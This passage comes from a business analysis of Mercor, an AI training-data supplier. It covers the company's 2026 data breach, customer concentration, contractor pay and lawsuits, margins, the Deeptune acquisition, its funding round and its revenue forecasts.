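The best-known figure for the amount of data comes from Lapsus$, an extortion group that claimed to have as much as four terabytes. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* puts the group's claim at hundreds of gigabytes, so the number may have changed as the story developed. Lapsus$ had a reason to exaggerate because it was trying to sell the data. It published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's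 AI systems.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks down the four terabytes using court filings and the hackers' own claims. About three terabytes were video interviews and identity documents, 939 gigabytes were source code, and 211 gigabytes were a user database. If that is right, roughly three-quarters of the data concerned people Mercor had interviewed.

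Orders for training data are a small part of the rest but could matter more to the labs, because they can reveal which weaknesses a lab is working on, how it selects examples and what instructions it gives to graders. Mercor had received such orders from several competing labs, so one breach could have exposed each lab's information to the others. Wired reported that the attackers might have obtained this kind of information, but neither Mercor nor the labs have confirmed it.

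### How Meta and the other labs responded

By early April, Meta had indefinitely suspended its work with Mercor. A Meta spokesman confirmed the suspension and said the company was investigating, according to Bindley (2026) in the Wall Street Journal.

The other large customers did not publicly follow. OpenAI said it was investigating but had not paused its projects, and The Next Web understood that Google was assessing the extent of the breach. Anthropic declined to comment to the Wall Street Journal. A lab could still have made smaller changes without announcing them, such as moving its most sensitive work to another supplier.

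Meta had not resumed work with Mercor by July 22, 2026, according to 茄子. The Next Web put it more strongly that month, writing in a headline on Dina (2026), *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, that the breach "cost it Meta". Neither company appears to have announced a return since then. Foody's November post mentions big tech but does not name Meta, and Meta is not on his list of investors.

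Meta had an unusually good alternative to Mercor because it owns 49% of Scale. OpenAI and Google were less likely to turn to Scale, so leaving Mercor would have meant moving projects to Handshake, Surge, Turing or a smaller supplier, or doing more of the work themselves. They may have stayed as much because switching was difficult as because they trusted Mercor's security.

### The contractors' lawsuits

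Contractors began suing almost immediately. Lisa Gill filed the first known class action on April 1 in federal court in Northern California. She claimed that Mercor lacked basic security protections and that the breach exposed the data of more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. She seeks damages for everyone in the country whose personal information the attackers obtained.

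HR Dive counted at least four such cases in the same court in April, all brought by independent contractors who had found work through Mercor. Bindley later put the total at seven or more. The law firms Hausfeld and Hall Attorneys filed one on April 21, according to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*.

Besides claims over the breach, plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients, and used recordings of job interviews to train AI models. They also allege that it trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Another suit accuses Mercor of breaking federal rules by sharing background checks and similar information with its partners. Mercor said it strongly disputes "the speculative claims in these lawsuits".

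The allegation that experts put former employers' confidential documents into training data could have the largest effect on revenue. A leak of interview recordings mainly harms contractors, and compensating them would add to Mercor's costs rather than reduce its revenue. If a court upheld the allegation about confidential documents, the labs that bought the data could also face claims and might want stricter checks before ordering more. The allegation is unproven, and the outcome of the suits is not publicly known.

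### What the growth after Meta's suspension shows

Mercor's run rate began its doubling from $1 billion to $2 billion about a month before the breach, so part of that growth came while Meta was still a customer. The growth after the suspension is a better test of whether Mercor could grow without Meta.

By Foody's figures, Mercor's run rate rose from about $1.2 billion at the end of March to $2 billion three months later. Other customers must have added more than that $800 million, because they also had to replace Meta's orders. If Meta had supplied 10% of revenue, or $120 million a year, spending by everyone else would have risen from $1.08 billion to $2 billion, or 85%, compared with 67% for the company as a whole. If Meta had supplied 20%, the others' spending would have more than doubled.

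Such fast growth elsewhere suggests that Meta was probably not one of Mercor's two or three biggest customers by March 2026.

Meta had also apparently ended a large project at Mercor, which stopped suddenly in November 2025. The project, code-named Musen, involved Meta's short-video content, and more than 5,000 people had at one point joined its Slack workspace, according to contractors in a Forbes report cited by 周一笑. Some contractors who had been earning $21 an hour were then invited to join another project, Nova, at $16. A Mercor spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate, and Foody later said that recruiting and onboarding materials had described the project as temporary.

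Musen suggests roughly how much a single order can be worth. If 5,000 people worked an assumed 20 hours a week at $21 an hour, they earned $2.1 million a week. Sacra puts contractors' share of revenue at 60–70%, so Mercor would have billed $3.0–3.5 million a week, or about $155–180 million annualized. That would have been over a fifth of Mercor's run rate at the time, which contractor pay suggests was about $750 million. Musen's actual billings were probably lower, because the 5,000 may include people who had stopped working but stayed in the Slack workspace.

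The end of Musen may also help explain why growth slowed to roughly 7% a month that winter. Mercor still reached $1 billion by about February, so other orders more than replaced the lost work. Some of those orders could have come from Meta, since the customer for Nova is unknown.

Mercor has survived the end of a very large project and the departure of Meta, but neither case shows that it could easily withstand losing OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those three were among its biggest customers in July 2026, and their orders probably made up for the lost orders from Meta.

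### The risk of relying on a few buyers

The Information points out that Mercor's business would suffer if one of the big AI companies switched to a rival. The damage would depend on that company's share of Mercor's revenue, but no breakdown by customer is available. If a lab that supplied a quarter of revenue had left when the run rate was $2 billion, the rate would have fallen to $1.5 billion, its level about a month earlier.

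Fast growth makes such a loss easier to recover from. Mercor would return to $2 billion in less than two months at the 19% monthly growth that Foody's figures imply for the spring, and in about five months at the 6% implied by its forecast for the second half of 2026. Meta's suspension came while other customers were increasing their spending very quickly, so it was a fairly mild test of Mercor's ability to recover.

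Most of Mercor's costs are contractor pay, which would fall along with revenue. Based on Sacra's figure for the share of revenue paid to contractors, losing $500 million of annual gross revenue would reduce net revenue by $150–200 million, leaving less to cover fixed costs such as staff.

Even a lab that doesn't switch suppliers can hurt Mercor by ending a large project, as Musen's contractors discovered. 茄子 mentions that large labs may build their own data operations. Some researchers also expect simulated software environments to replace some of the feedback that people now provide. Mercor sells such environments, but each training run would require fewer experts if labs could reuse the environments or generate the tasks automatically.

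A change in training methods would be especially serious because it could lead every lab to buy less expert data at once. The same could happen if investors become less willing to finance the labs' losses. Having five large customers protects Mercor if one of them chooses a competitor, but does little if all five buy less.

Appen, an older Australian data supplier, has suffered from both problems. Google, which accounted for about 30% of its business, ended its contract in early 2024. Appen's revenue had started falling well before then, and it fell for four years in a row to an expected total of about $155 million in 2025, according to the newsletter Selina's Stack. Appen was built around low-paid work such as labelling images, often for less than $10 an hour, and AI developers came to need less of it. Mercor sells the expert work that partly replaced it, and would face a similar decline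 only if labs stopped needing that work too.

TBPN Digest (2025) draws a more encouraging comparison between Mercor's dependence on roughly a dozen large customers and Nvidia's early dependence on the biggest cloud companies, which did not stop Nvidia from becoming enormously valuable. But Nvidia's customers had few other places to buy chips of the same quality. A lab unhappy with Mercor can choose among at least five sizable suppliers, and many of Mercor's experts could sign up with them too.

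周一笑 argues instead that OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly depend on suppliers such as Mercor, because as the leading models become more alike, the quality of post-training data decides which one wins. Mercor would have bargaining power if it had exclusive data that clearly improved a model. But labs buy similar work from several companies, and Mercor has not published evidence that its data is better than its rivals'. Meta's departure also suggests that a lab can do without Mercor.

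### Mercor's answer

Mercor's founders are confident that growth will continue, and Foody argues that better models increase the need for specialized human knowledge. In his November post, he also presents corporate customers as an extension of the existing business, because they draw on the same experts, grading methods and training software as the labs. He says that what Mercor learns from each group helps it serve the other, since labs want models that can do valuable work and companies are the best place to see what that work involves.

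That sentence might worry a cautious customer. A bank that shows Mercor how its analysts work would want to know how much of that knowledge could reach OpenAI or Google. Mercor could share general lessons, such as which types of task models find difficult, without passing on confidential information. But after the March breach, it may have to work harder to convince new customers of this.

Osvald Nitski, Mercor's chief product officer, discussed the company's dependence on frontier labs in 20Product's *Mercor CPO on Revenue Concentration from Frontier Labs* (2026), a podcast released four days after The Information's report. According to the episode's full title, large companies are scared to partner with frontier labs. Such companies might prefer to have an independent supplier adapt an open model for them. If Mercor did this work, it would earn revenue that does not depend on the labs'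 budgets, but it would also help those companies buy less from its biggest customers.

Mercor offers a compromise, which it calls an "open box", to labs that are thinking of doing the work themselves. The lab keeps control of the data, uses its own software and can work with the experts directly, while Mercor recruits, screens and manages them. According to 周一笑, Mercor acknowledges that training data has become core intellectual property for labs. The offer also addresses one concern raised by the breach, because data kept on a lab's own systems is harder to steal from Mercor.

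However, it could make the lab easier to lose. A lab that already has the software, the grading standards and a direct working relationship with the experts needs only a new recruiter to replace Mercor. Mercor might also have to charge less for recruiting and managing people than for delivering finished data. It told investors that labs' share of its revenue would fall in the coming years. In the first half of 2026, though, a 10% cut in the labs' spending would have cost it $56 million, slightly more than all its other customers paid.

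## How many contractors Mercor pays, and what it keeps

More than 30,000 contractors work for Mercor in a typical week, and Mercor pays them about two-thirds of its gross revenue. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so the amount it keeps has grown faster than its sales.

### Five million people in the network, 30,000 at work

In his November post, Foody described "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. Mercor was paying contractors over $3 million a day in the summer, which would come to about 60 cents a day each if it were split among five million people.

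| Group | Size | Who it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Over 5 million, November 2026 | Presumably anyone with a profile on the platform |
| Ever hired | Over 100,000 | Everyone who has worked on at least one project |
| Active in a week | Over 30,000, May 2026 | People working that week |

The number of contractors ever hired comes from Sacra. The weekly number comes from 周一笑, who warns that people in the network may have no work from Mercor and may also work for its competitors. Fewer than 1% of people in the network are active in any one week.

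Contrary Research already put the number of active contractors in October 2025 at over 30,000. They lived in more than 45 countries; India had the most, followed by the United States. Between then and May 2026, Mercor's payouts rose from over $1.5 million a day to over $2 million. "Over 30,000" is probably a round number that Mercor has not updated. If the number of contractors had stayed near 30,000, their average earnings would have risen from about $350 to $470 a week. At $470 a week each, the summer's payouts would have been enough to pay about 45,000 people.

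Either way, most contractors work part-time. At the average rate of $85 an hour, $470 pays for five or six hours of work. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes one contractor, a San Francisco pediatrician named Melania Poonacha, who works ten hours a week.

### Pay by type of work

Hourly rates range from less than a fifth to almost three times the average. The website AI Productivity reports the highest rate, for a dermatologist, which is above Contrary Research's reported maximum of $200.

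| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist helping to build health care tools | Up to $250 | AI Productivity |
| Other top specialists | Up to $200 | Contrary Research |
| Poet judging emotional expression | $150 | AI Productivity |
| Average, October 2025 | $85 | Contrary Research |
| Lawyer bilingual in Chinese | $70–80 | 周一笑 |
| Social media marketer writing video captions | $45 | AI Productivity |
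| General work on short videos | $16–21 | 周一笑 |

The lawyer's job required an advanced law degree, native Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China. Applicants had to pass two AI interviews and a paid trial. Those who got the job would translate and rewrite Chinese legal material and check its terminology, for at least 20 hours a week over an expected two months. They would earn roughly $12,000–14,000 in total, with no promise of another project.

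### How Mercor adds and drops thousands of people

Labs can add several thousand people at short notice and drop them just as quickly. Mercor pays contractors only while they are working, so they go without pay between projects, when a company with salaried staff would still have to pay them. 周一笑 points out that the flexibility labs value also puts pressure on Mercor's operations.

The best-documented case is Musen, the Meta project with more than 5,000 people in its Slack workspace. Contractors labelled people and products in short videos to train AI models to identify them, according to Forbes. They complained that in the last few weeks Mercor had sometimes paused the project and cut their promised hours.

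Even so, many expected Musen to continue. One contractor told Business Insider that people running the project "kept stressing how happy the client was" and said it would last until the end of the year. On November 11, 2025, Mercor told them the project was ending because of "project scope changes" (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*).

Mercor then invited some of them to join Nova at $16 an hour instead of $21, a cut of 24%. Two people who received the offer told Business Insider that the work looked similar. In its email, Mercor promised steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours, and said the new rate would "offer greater earning stability". Someone who had worked 20 hours a week on Musen would need to work just over 26 hours on Nova to earn the same amount.

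A Mercor spokesperson called the reporting inaccurate but would not say which details were wrong, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Foody replied that Mercor had described Musen as temporary from the start, which addresses its sudden end but not the lower pay for similar work.

Musen is also a reason to doubt that $85 is the pay for a typical hour. At that average, the $10.5 million Mercor was paying each week in late October 2025 would cover about 124,000 hours. If 5,000 people on Musen each worked 20 hours a week, they would account for 100,000 of those hours but only $2.1 million of the pay. The remaining hours would have to pay over $350 each, well above even the dermatologist's rate. Either Musen's contractors worked far fewer hours than that, or Mercor's average isn't weighted by hours worked.

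### Time tracking on contractors' computers

On some hourly projects, Mercor records working time with a program called Insightful, which can take regular screenshots of the contractor's screen. 周一笑 reports that Mercor's published policy requires a person to review the screenshots and the circumstances before deducting any hours. On other projects, Mercor pays for each finished piece of work, so hours matter less.

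Plaintiffs in a class action filed in October 2025 allege that the monitoring software is intrusive and that workers had to install it on their own computers without compensation. Some of the lawsuits filed after the data breach also involve monitoring. Mercor disputes those suits.

Monitoring could also matter in disputes over employment status, because American courts generally consider how much control a company has over someone's work when deciding whether that person is an employee. Mercor can argue that it checks hours only to verify bills, and that contractors choose when to work.

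### Lawsuits over employment status

The October 2025 suit, filed in California against Mercor and OpenAI, is mainly about employment status. According to Contrary Research, the workers accuse the companies of deliberately treating employees as contractors and so denying them overtime pay, meal breaks and expense reimbursement. They seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The outcome is not publicly known.

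A second suit, White v. Mercor.io, reached a federal court in Texas on May 8, 2026. It alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration, where a private arbitrator would decide it instead of a court (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Workers often have to bring arbitration claims one at a time, which would reduce the risk of a single large award. No ruling on Mercor's request is publicly known.

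Mercor's position, stated in its terms for contractors, is that they are independent in every engagement. Its competitors use similar arrangements and have faced similar claims. Workers sued Surge AI in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a case in San Francisco, the law firm King & Siegel writes in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. (Scale has meanwhile dropped its own trade-secret suit against Mercor, Sacra reports.)

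At a $2 billion run rate, Mercor earns $12.5 million in gross profit in about a week, so a settlement of that size would do little damage. Treating contractors as employees would cost much more. American employers pay 7.65% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes. If half of contractor pay went to people in the United States, those taxes would come to about $51 million a year, or 2.6% of gross revenue. Overtime and benefits would add to that.

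The legal test is also changing. The US Labor Department released a final rule on contractor status in November 2026, according to Littler's *Policy Week in Review* (2026). California has its own, stricter law, so the federal rule would not settle the California case.

### Reported fraud

Mercor accused an early employee of embezzling money while he managed a project for Anthropic. Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, citing Forbes, reports that he paid his father and brother hundreds of thousands of dollars labeled as bonuses.

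A former colleague told Gazetteer SF that the father had done most of the project, which required PhD-level knowledge of computer science. Mercor's payroll system could not pay contractors daily, so the employee often sent money through Venmo and recorded it as "special bonuses". The colleague said most early employees knew about this for much of 2025. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said the founders did not know. Mercor fired the employee after a new hire reported the bonuses. The employee declined to comment.

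According to Sacra, Forbes also reported that Mercor suspected North Korean workers had got into its contractor network. Mercor says it recovered the fraudulent payments and that customers lost no money. The reported bonuses are tiny compared with weekly payouts of more than $10 million, so they would have barely affected the margin. Labs could be more worried about contractors hiding their identities, because labs pay for work by experts whose credentials Mercor has checked.

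### Gross profit at a $2 billion run rate

茄子's summary of The Information's report on Mercor's financial documents gives the contractors' share, about two-thirds, and both gross margins. The revenue figures below for 2025 and the second quarter are the earlier estimates.

| Period | Gross revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $361 million | 27% | $97 million |
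| April to June 2026 | $370 million | 33% | $122 million |
| A year at the June 2026 run rate | $2 billion | 33% | $660 million |

Mercor therefore earned more gross profit in those three months than in all of 2025. At a $2 billion run rate, the 2025 margin would produce $540 million a year in gross profit, and the higher margin would add $120 million.

Contrary Research reported a figure of 35% for February 2024, which could have been either a mark-up on contractor pay or a share of the bill. It was probably a mark-up, because Mercor's 27% margin in 2025 is equivalent to a mark-up of 37%. By the second quarter of 2026, the mark-up had risen to about 49%. At these average mark-ups, a lab's bill for an expert earning $85 an hour would have risen from $116 to $127 an hour.

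Contractor pay and gross profit together make up almost all of Mercor's second-quarter revenue, which leaves very little room for other direct costs. Most of what Mercor spends on running AI models must therefore come out of gross profit. Foody writes that this spending is three times what Mercor spends on employees' salaries. Sacra counts more than 400 full-time employees. Assuming they earn an average of $200,000, Mercor would spend $80 million a year on salaries and $240 million on AI models, together about half of the $660 million.

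### Free cash flow

Mercor had positive free cash flow in early 2026, according to Sacra, meaning it had cash left after paying its running costs and buying equipment. Augment's *Handshake*, a page on a site for trading shares in private companies, also calls Mercor "FCF-profitable" in its summary of an April report by The Information. Sacra may be relying on the same report, and neither Sacra nor Augment gives an amount.

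The later doubling of the run rate could have strained Mercor's cash even as it raised profits. Assuming again that labs take 60 days to pay, the contractor pay Mercor has to cover in the meantime would have risen from about $110 million to $220 million. The extra $110 million would use up most of the second quarter's gross profit, before Mercor paid for staff or AI models. Faster payment from the labs would reduce the strain, but Mercor's payment terms are not public.

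### Handshake keeps a similar share

Augment reports that Mercor had net revenue of more than $300–400 million on gross revenue of over $1 billion, which suggests that it kept between 30% and 40%. According to the same summary, Handshake, whose AI training business was almost as large as Mercor's in April 2026, kept about $300 million a year, or about 30%, of its nearly $1 billion in gross annualized revenue.

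Asplund's net figure for Handshake is higher, at about $450 million, but it covers the whole company, including roughly $150 million from its college job site. In a separate comparison of the two companies, he estimates a gross margin of 25–40% for Handshake's AI training business. Mercor may keep slightly more of each dollar, but the ranges overlap too much to be sure. Any advantage is small compared with the difference between either company and a typical software business.

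### What could have raised Mercor's margin

Mercor has not publicly explained why its margin rose by six percentage points. It may have charged labs more, paid contractors less, automated some of the work, or sold more products that need less new labor. The only direct evidence is for lower pay, and it comes from one project.

If 5,000 people moved from Musen to Nova and worked 20 hours a week, the $5 cut in hourly pay would save Mercor about $6.5 million a quarter. That is 1.8% of its estimated second-quarter revenue and would explain less than a third of the rise in its margin. The saving was probably smaller, because some contractors may have refused the offer and the customer may have paid less. For lower pay to explain the whole rise, Mercor would have had to cut its average pay rate by about 8% without lowering its prices. The latest average it has published is October's $85.

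Mercor could have reached a 33% margin by charging about 9% more while keeping pay unchanged. Demand in the spring was strong enough to make this possible. But labs could turn to several other suppliers, and Handshake's similar margin suggests that Mercor had little room to charge more than its rivals. No public contract or price list shows whether Mercor raised its prices.

Foody says Mercor's spending on AI models "pays for itself by making our team better at their jobs". Savings on office staff would increase the company's profit but not its gross margin, which depends mainly on contractor pay. Automation raises the gross margin if Mercor charges a fixed price and needs fewer paid contractor hours to deliver the work. For example, if a lab pays $1,000 for a task that costs Mercor $730 in contractor pay, using an AI check to replace one hour of an $85-an-hour reviewer's time raises the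 margin from 27% to 35.5%. If Mercor bills by the hour, it also loses the revenue from that hour, and the margin stays the same. Mercor has not said how many contractor hours its software saves.

Ready-made data could raise Mercor's margin considerably, because the company pays experts once and can sell the same task again. If a task that cost Mercor $730 sold to one lab for $1,000 and later to another for $500, the margin would be 51%. Assuming ready-made data earned a 60% margin and everything else stayed at 27%, it would need to make up about 18% of revenue to bring the overall margin to 33%. That would have been roughly $67 million in the second quarter. 茄子 reports that Mercor's forecast to investors of still higher margins relies partly on a change in what it sells, but the company has not published revenue by product.

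Some of the improvement may have come from other costs. 茄子 gives margins for both periods but only one figure for the contractors' share, two-thirds. If contractors also received two-thirds in 2025, other direct costs were about 6% of revenue that year and almost nothing in the second quarter of 2026. Those costs may have grown more slowly than sales, or Mercor may have stopped counting some of them as direct costs, which would raise its gross margin without saving any money.

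## What Mercor did after reaching $2 billion, July to December 2026

On July 9, 2026, three days after Foody announced the $2 billion run rate, Mercor said it was buying Deeptune, a New York startup that builds copies of workplace software for AI agents to practise in. Bloomberg reported the same day that Mercor was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion. Mercor had completed the acquisition and the funding round by November 10. It told investors that AI labs, which supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, would supply less than a third by 2030.

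### The purchase of Deeptune

Deeptune's chief executive, Tim Lupo, calls its products "training gyms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). An agent can make mistakes in a simulated spreadsheet or a queue of Salesforce requests without affecting a real company's records. Foody (2026) writes in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune* that the team recreated hundreds of business applications in two years and sold environments to leading labs. Mercor was also already a customer.

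Mercor's experts already write tasks and grading criteria for environments. Mercor now owns the software too, so it can sell finished environments and keep the money it used to pay Deeptune.

Foody argues that models can now learn almost any task that someone can define and score, but that they have too few places to practise. He was making this argument to justify a purchase, but he had acted on the same view in February, when Mercor bought Sepal AI. Sepal already worked for some "early enterprise teams" as well as labs, according to Orrick's *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026).

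### Foody's personal stake in Deeptune

Foody had personally invested in Deeptune in March 2026, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $43 million funding round. He said a future acquisition was "in a lot of ways the main motivation", according to Lazarus (2026) in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. Dina calls this a conflict-of-interest question. Foody would gain as a Deeptune shareholder from a high price, which he should have wanted to avoid as Mercor's chief executive.

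Foody's much larger stake in Mercor gave him little reason to overpay for Deeptune. Each of Mercor's three founders would be worth an estimated $4.3 billion at a $20 billion valuation, according to *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Nieva, 2026). If nearly all of that is Mercor stock, Foody owns about 21% of the company, and every extra $1 million Mercor paid for Deeptune cost him roughly $215,000. Overpaying would benefit him only if he owned more than 21% of Deeptune, which is unlikely for an individual who joined a round led by a large venture firm.

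Foody already expected Mercor to buy Deeptune when he bought shares in it himself, which gave him a conflict of interest. If Deeptune's value rose between March and July, part of the gain went to him instead of Mercor's other shareholders. As an investor, he may also have seen financial information that competing bidders did not have. Companies usually handle such conflicts by having directors with no stake in the target approve the deal. Mercor did not disclose the price, and it is not publicly known who approved the deal.

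### From the July talks to the $750 million round

In July, Mercor told investors that it had at least one term sheet at $20 billion, Dina writes, citing Bloomberg. A term sheet is an investor's written offer, usually not binding on either side. Mercor planned to raise $500 million and close the round by the end of the month, according to Nieva.

The round took longer, and on August 19 The Information reported that Nvidia had discussed joining it. 周一笑 reported that as of September 10 there was no confirmation that the round had closed. Mercor announced it on November 10, at $750 million and the same $20 billion valuation. Mercor may have signed the deal well before announcing it, or spent the autumn adding investors. The larger amount suggests it had no trouble finding them.

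The $750 million round included a tender offer, in which employees sell some of their own shares to investors, so Mercor itself received only part of the money. It has not said how much went to employees, Riley reports. Mercor also did not name a lead investor, who would normally negotiate the price. Felicis, which led both of the 2025 rounds, took part again.

Foody confirmed in November that Nvidia had invested in Mercor, making Nvidia both a shareholder and a customer. Nvidia also uses Scale's data and joined Scale's 2024 funding round, according to PYMNTS. Such arrangements raise the suspicion that the investor is buying the startup's products to increase the value of its stake.

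Nvidia would lose money if it bought data just to raise the value of its stake in Mercor. Suppose it invested $100 million for 0.5% of Mercor and spends $40 million a quarter on data. If Mercor is valued at ten times gross revenue, those orders would add $1.6 billion to its valuation, but Nvidia's share of the increase would be only $8 million, against $160 million a year in spending. A more realistic risk is that Nvidia cuts its spending on AI, and Mercor loses a customer and a source of funding at the same time.

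Salesforce and Zoom also invested. Salesforce's software is among the products that Deeptune copies.

### The valuation compared with revenue and gross profit

Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, which was 10 times its June run rate and about 30 times the gross profit it would earn in a year at that pace. The table uses a gross margin of 27% for 2025 and 33% for the 2026 run rates.

| Valuation | Revenue it is compared with | Gross revenue | Multiple | Gross profit | Multiple |
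|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, October 2025 | September 2025 run rate | $500 million | 20 | $135 million | 74 |
| $20 billion | Revenue in the year to June 2026 | about $920 million | 22 | about $275 million | 73 |
| $20 billion | June 2026 run rate | $2 billion | 10 | $660 million | 30 |
| $20 billion | Sacra's estimate for October 2026 | $3 billion | 6.7 | $990 million | 20 |

A valuation of 30 times gross profit is in line with Asplund's April estimate that the market valued data suppliers at about 30 times annualized net revenue.

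Mercor's valuation doubled in a year while its run rate quadrupled, so investors paid less for each dollar of revenue than they had in October 2025. The real drop was smaller than the table suggests, because contractor pay implies a run rate of about $750 million by late October. That would put the valuation that month at 13 times gross revenue and 49 times gross profit. Some decline was to be expected, since Mercor's own forecast for the second half of 2026 implied growth of only 6% a month.

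If Sacra's $3 billion estimate is right, the price investors agreed to in July was a bargain by November. But they may have seen the same growth and still been unwilling to pay more because so much of it came from a few labs.

### Forecasts for customers and margins

Mercor forecasts that it will have different customers and much higher margins. The figures for 2027 to 2030 come from 茄子, except the 57%, which 周一笑 reports.

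| Period | Gross margin | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | 33% (second quarter) | AI labs pay about 91% |
| 2027 | 46% | No figure |
| 2028 | No figure | AI startups and large companies together pay more than the labs |
| 2030 | 56% | Large companies pay 57%, AI labs less than a third |

The large companies are the "Fortune 2000", and the AI startups include app developers that need to test models they have customized. The 2030 figures leave roughly 10% or more of revenue for these startups.

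Mercor could not easily reach such margins by raising its prices, because labs already have several other suppliers. A lab now pays about $127 an hour for an expert who earns $85. It would pay $157 at a 46% margin and $193 at 56%.

Mercor would therefore have to sell more products that need little new labor, such as ready-made tasks and Deeptune's software. If, as before, these earn a 60% margin and everything else earns 27%, their share of revenue would have to grow from about 18% in the second quarter of 2026 to 58% in 2027 and 88% in 2030. Mercor would have very little time to reach the 2027 share.

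### The $69 billion forecast for 2030

Mercor also predicted total revenue of nearly $69 billion for 2030, according to 周一笑, who attributes the figure to fundraising materials obtained by The Information. 茄子's summary of The Information's July report includes the 2030 margin and customer forecasts but no revenue forecast, so only 周一笑's account supports the figure.

Mercor's revenue for 2026 will be about $1.8 billion if it meets its year-end forecast. To reach $69 billion four years later, it would have to grow 38-fold, or by about 150% a year:

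| Year | Revenue at that growth rate |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.8 billion |
| 2027 | $4.5 billion |
| 2028 | $11 billion |
| 2029 | $28 billion |
| 2030 | $69 billion |

If Sacra's October estimate is correct, 2026 revenue will be closer to $2 billion, and the required growth falls to about 140% a year. That is still faster than Mercor's forecast for late 2026, which is growth from $2 billion to $2.8 billion in six months, equivalent to 96% a year. Growth would therefore have to speed up as the company became many times larger.

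The customer forecasts make the total look even more ambitious. Large companies would pay Mercor about $39 billion in 2030, an average of nearly $20 million each if all 2,000 of them were customers. AI labs could pay up to $23 billion, about 14 times as much as in 2026, despite their falling share. Customers outside the labs paid roughly $55 million in the first half of 2026 and would have to pay at least $5.5 billion in 2028 on this path.

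By comparison, Oxford Economics projects that the entire American data annotation market will be worth $10–19 billion in 2030. Mercor would have to win a large share of what companies spend on deploying AI, a much bigger market with many more competitors. It would also need an enormous workforce. At a 56% margin, up to $30 billion would go to contractors, enough to pay 1.2 million people $470 a week, the figure estimated earlier.

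The investors seem to have doubted that Mercor's revenue would reach $69 billion in 2030. At a 56% gross margin, that revenue would produce almost $39 billion in gross profit. Even if the company were worth only five times its gross profit, it would be worth $193 billion, and anyone who bought shares at a $20 billion valuation would have earned about 76% a year. Investors confident of such a return would have bid the price up.

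A misplaced digit is another possibility. Revenue of $6.9 billion in 2030 would require growth of 40% a year, a more ordinary forecast for a company of this kind. But there is no direct evidence of an error, and Foody does describe the business in very large terms. In July he wrote that training agents was becoming "one of the largest categories of work in the economy".

### Orders from outside the labs since July

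Nvidia bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of data from Mercor in one quarter, and no other order reported since July has a known size. These purchases are weak evidence of demand from ordinary companies, because Nvidia uses the data to train its general-purpose Nemotron models, much as an AI lab would.

According to Sacra, Mercor now sells Mercor Enterprise AI, which records how a company's staff do a job, turns this into instructions for an agent, and uses the agent's mistakes to improve it. The work usually starts with a private benchmark. Hiremath, now co-chief executive, told Riley that a model can do well on a public test and still fail to handle a particular business's rules and exceptions. Mercor has also opened offices in New York and London to be closer to customers.

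Mercor's *Enterprise AI meets human intelligence*, for example, describes an agent that Mercor built for an unnamed technology company to respond when the company's systems fail. Mercor tested each version on past incidents, using success criteria set by the company's engineers, and reports that the median time to contain a problem fell by more than half. The page does not give the price or the number of companies that have bought something similar.

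Jai Das, president of Sapphire Ventures, expects companies to buy more as open models become good enough to build on, according to Riley. Sapphire had just invested in Mercor. Foody makes the same argument in his November post. If corporate customers spent an average of $10 million a year each, Mercor would need about 550 of them to bring in $5.5 billion in 2028.

Foody told Lazarus in July that all of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies except Tesla were customers, and that every frontier lab had expanded its orders since the March data breach. But Meta, one of the seven, had still not resumed work with Mercor later that month. Foody may have been counting Meta as a customer while its work was on hold, and he may not regard it as a frontier lab. His claim about expanded orders is still plausible for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because Mercor could hardly have grown so fast in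 the spring without larger orders from at least some of its biggest customers.

### Why demand for expert work could keep growing

Foody's main argument for lasting demand is that AI has reached only a small part of the economy. The United States has more than 800 occupations, and he writes that each involves work that nobody has yet tested a model on.

The size of that opportunity depends on how many tasks each occupation needs. Suppose a lab wants 2,000 tasks, slightly more than Mercor used in its largest published training experiment, for each of 800 occupations. At the usual price of $200–2,000 each, those 1.6 million tasks would cost between $320 million and $3.2 billion. If five labs each bought a full set, they would spend up to $16 billion across all suppliers. This could support Mercor at its present size for several years, but it is far too little for $69 billion a year unless labs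 keep replacing the tasks.

They may well have to. Models' scores on Mercor's benchmarks have risen so quickly that labs will soon need harder tasks.

Harder tasks also tend to take longer. Experts needed an average of 1.37 hours for the APEX-Agents tasks that they did from scratch, which costs about $116 at $85 an hour. Having one expert check a task that takes a full work week in the same way would cost $3,400, before counting the time to write it. A lab could order far fewer tasks and still spend more on experts.

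But the rapid rise in scores could also be a bad sign for Mercor. If models can learn new kinds of office work from a few thousand examples, and what they learn in one profession helps them in others, labs might not need a full set of examples for every one of the 800 occupations. In Mercor's own experiments, models improved somewhat on work outside the training tasks.

Foody adds that an agent must know how a particular company works, including its systems and standards. Companies change their software and policies, so Mercor could get repeat orders. However, the people who know a bank's approval rules, for example, are mostly its own employees. Mercor could organize their knowledge and sell the software, but its network of five million outside experts would be less of an advantage.

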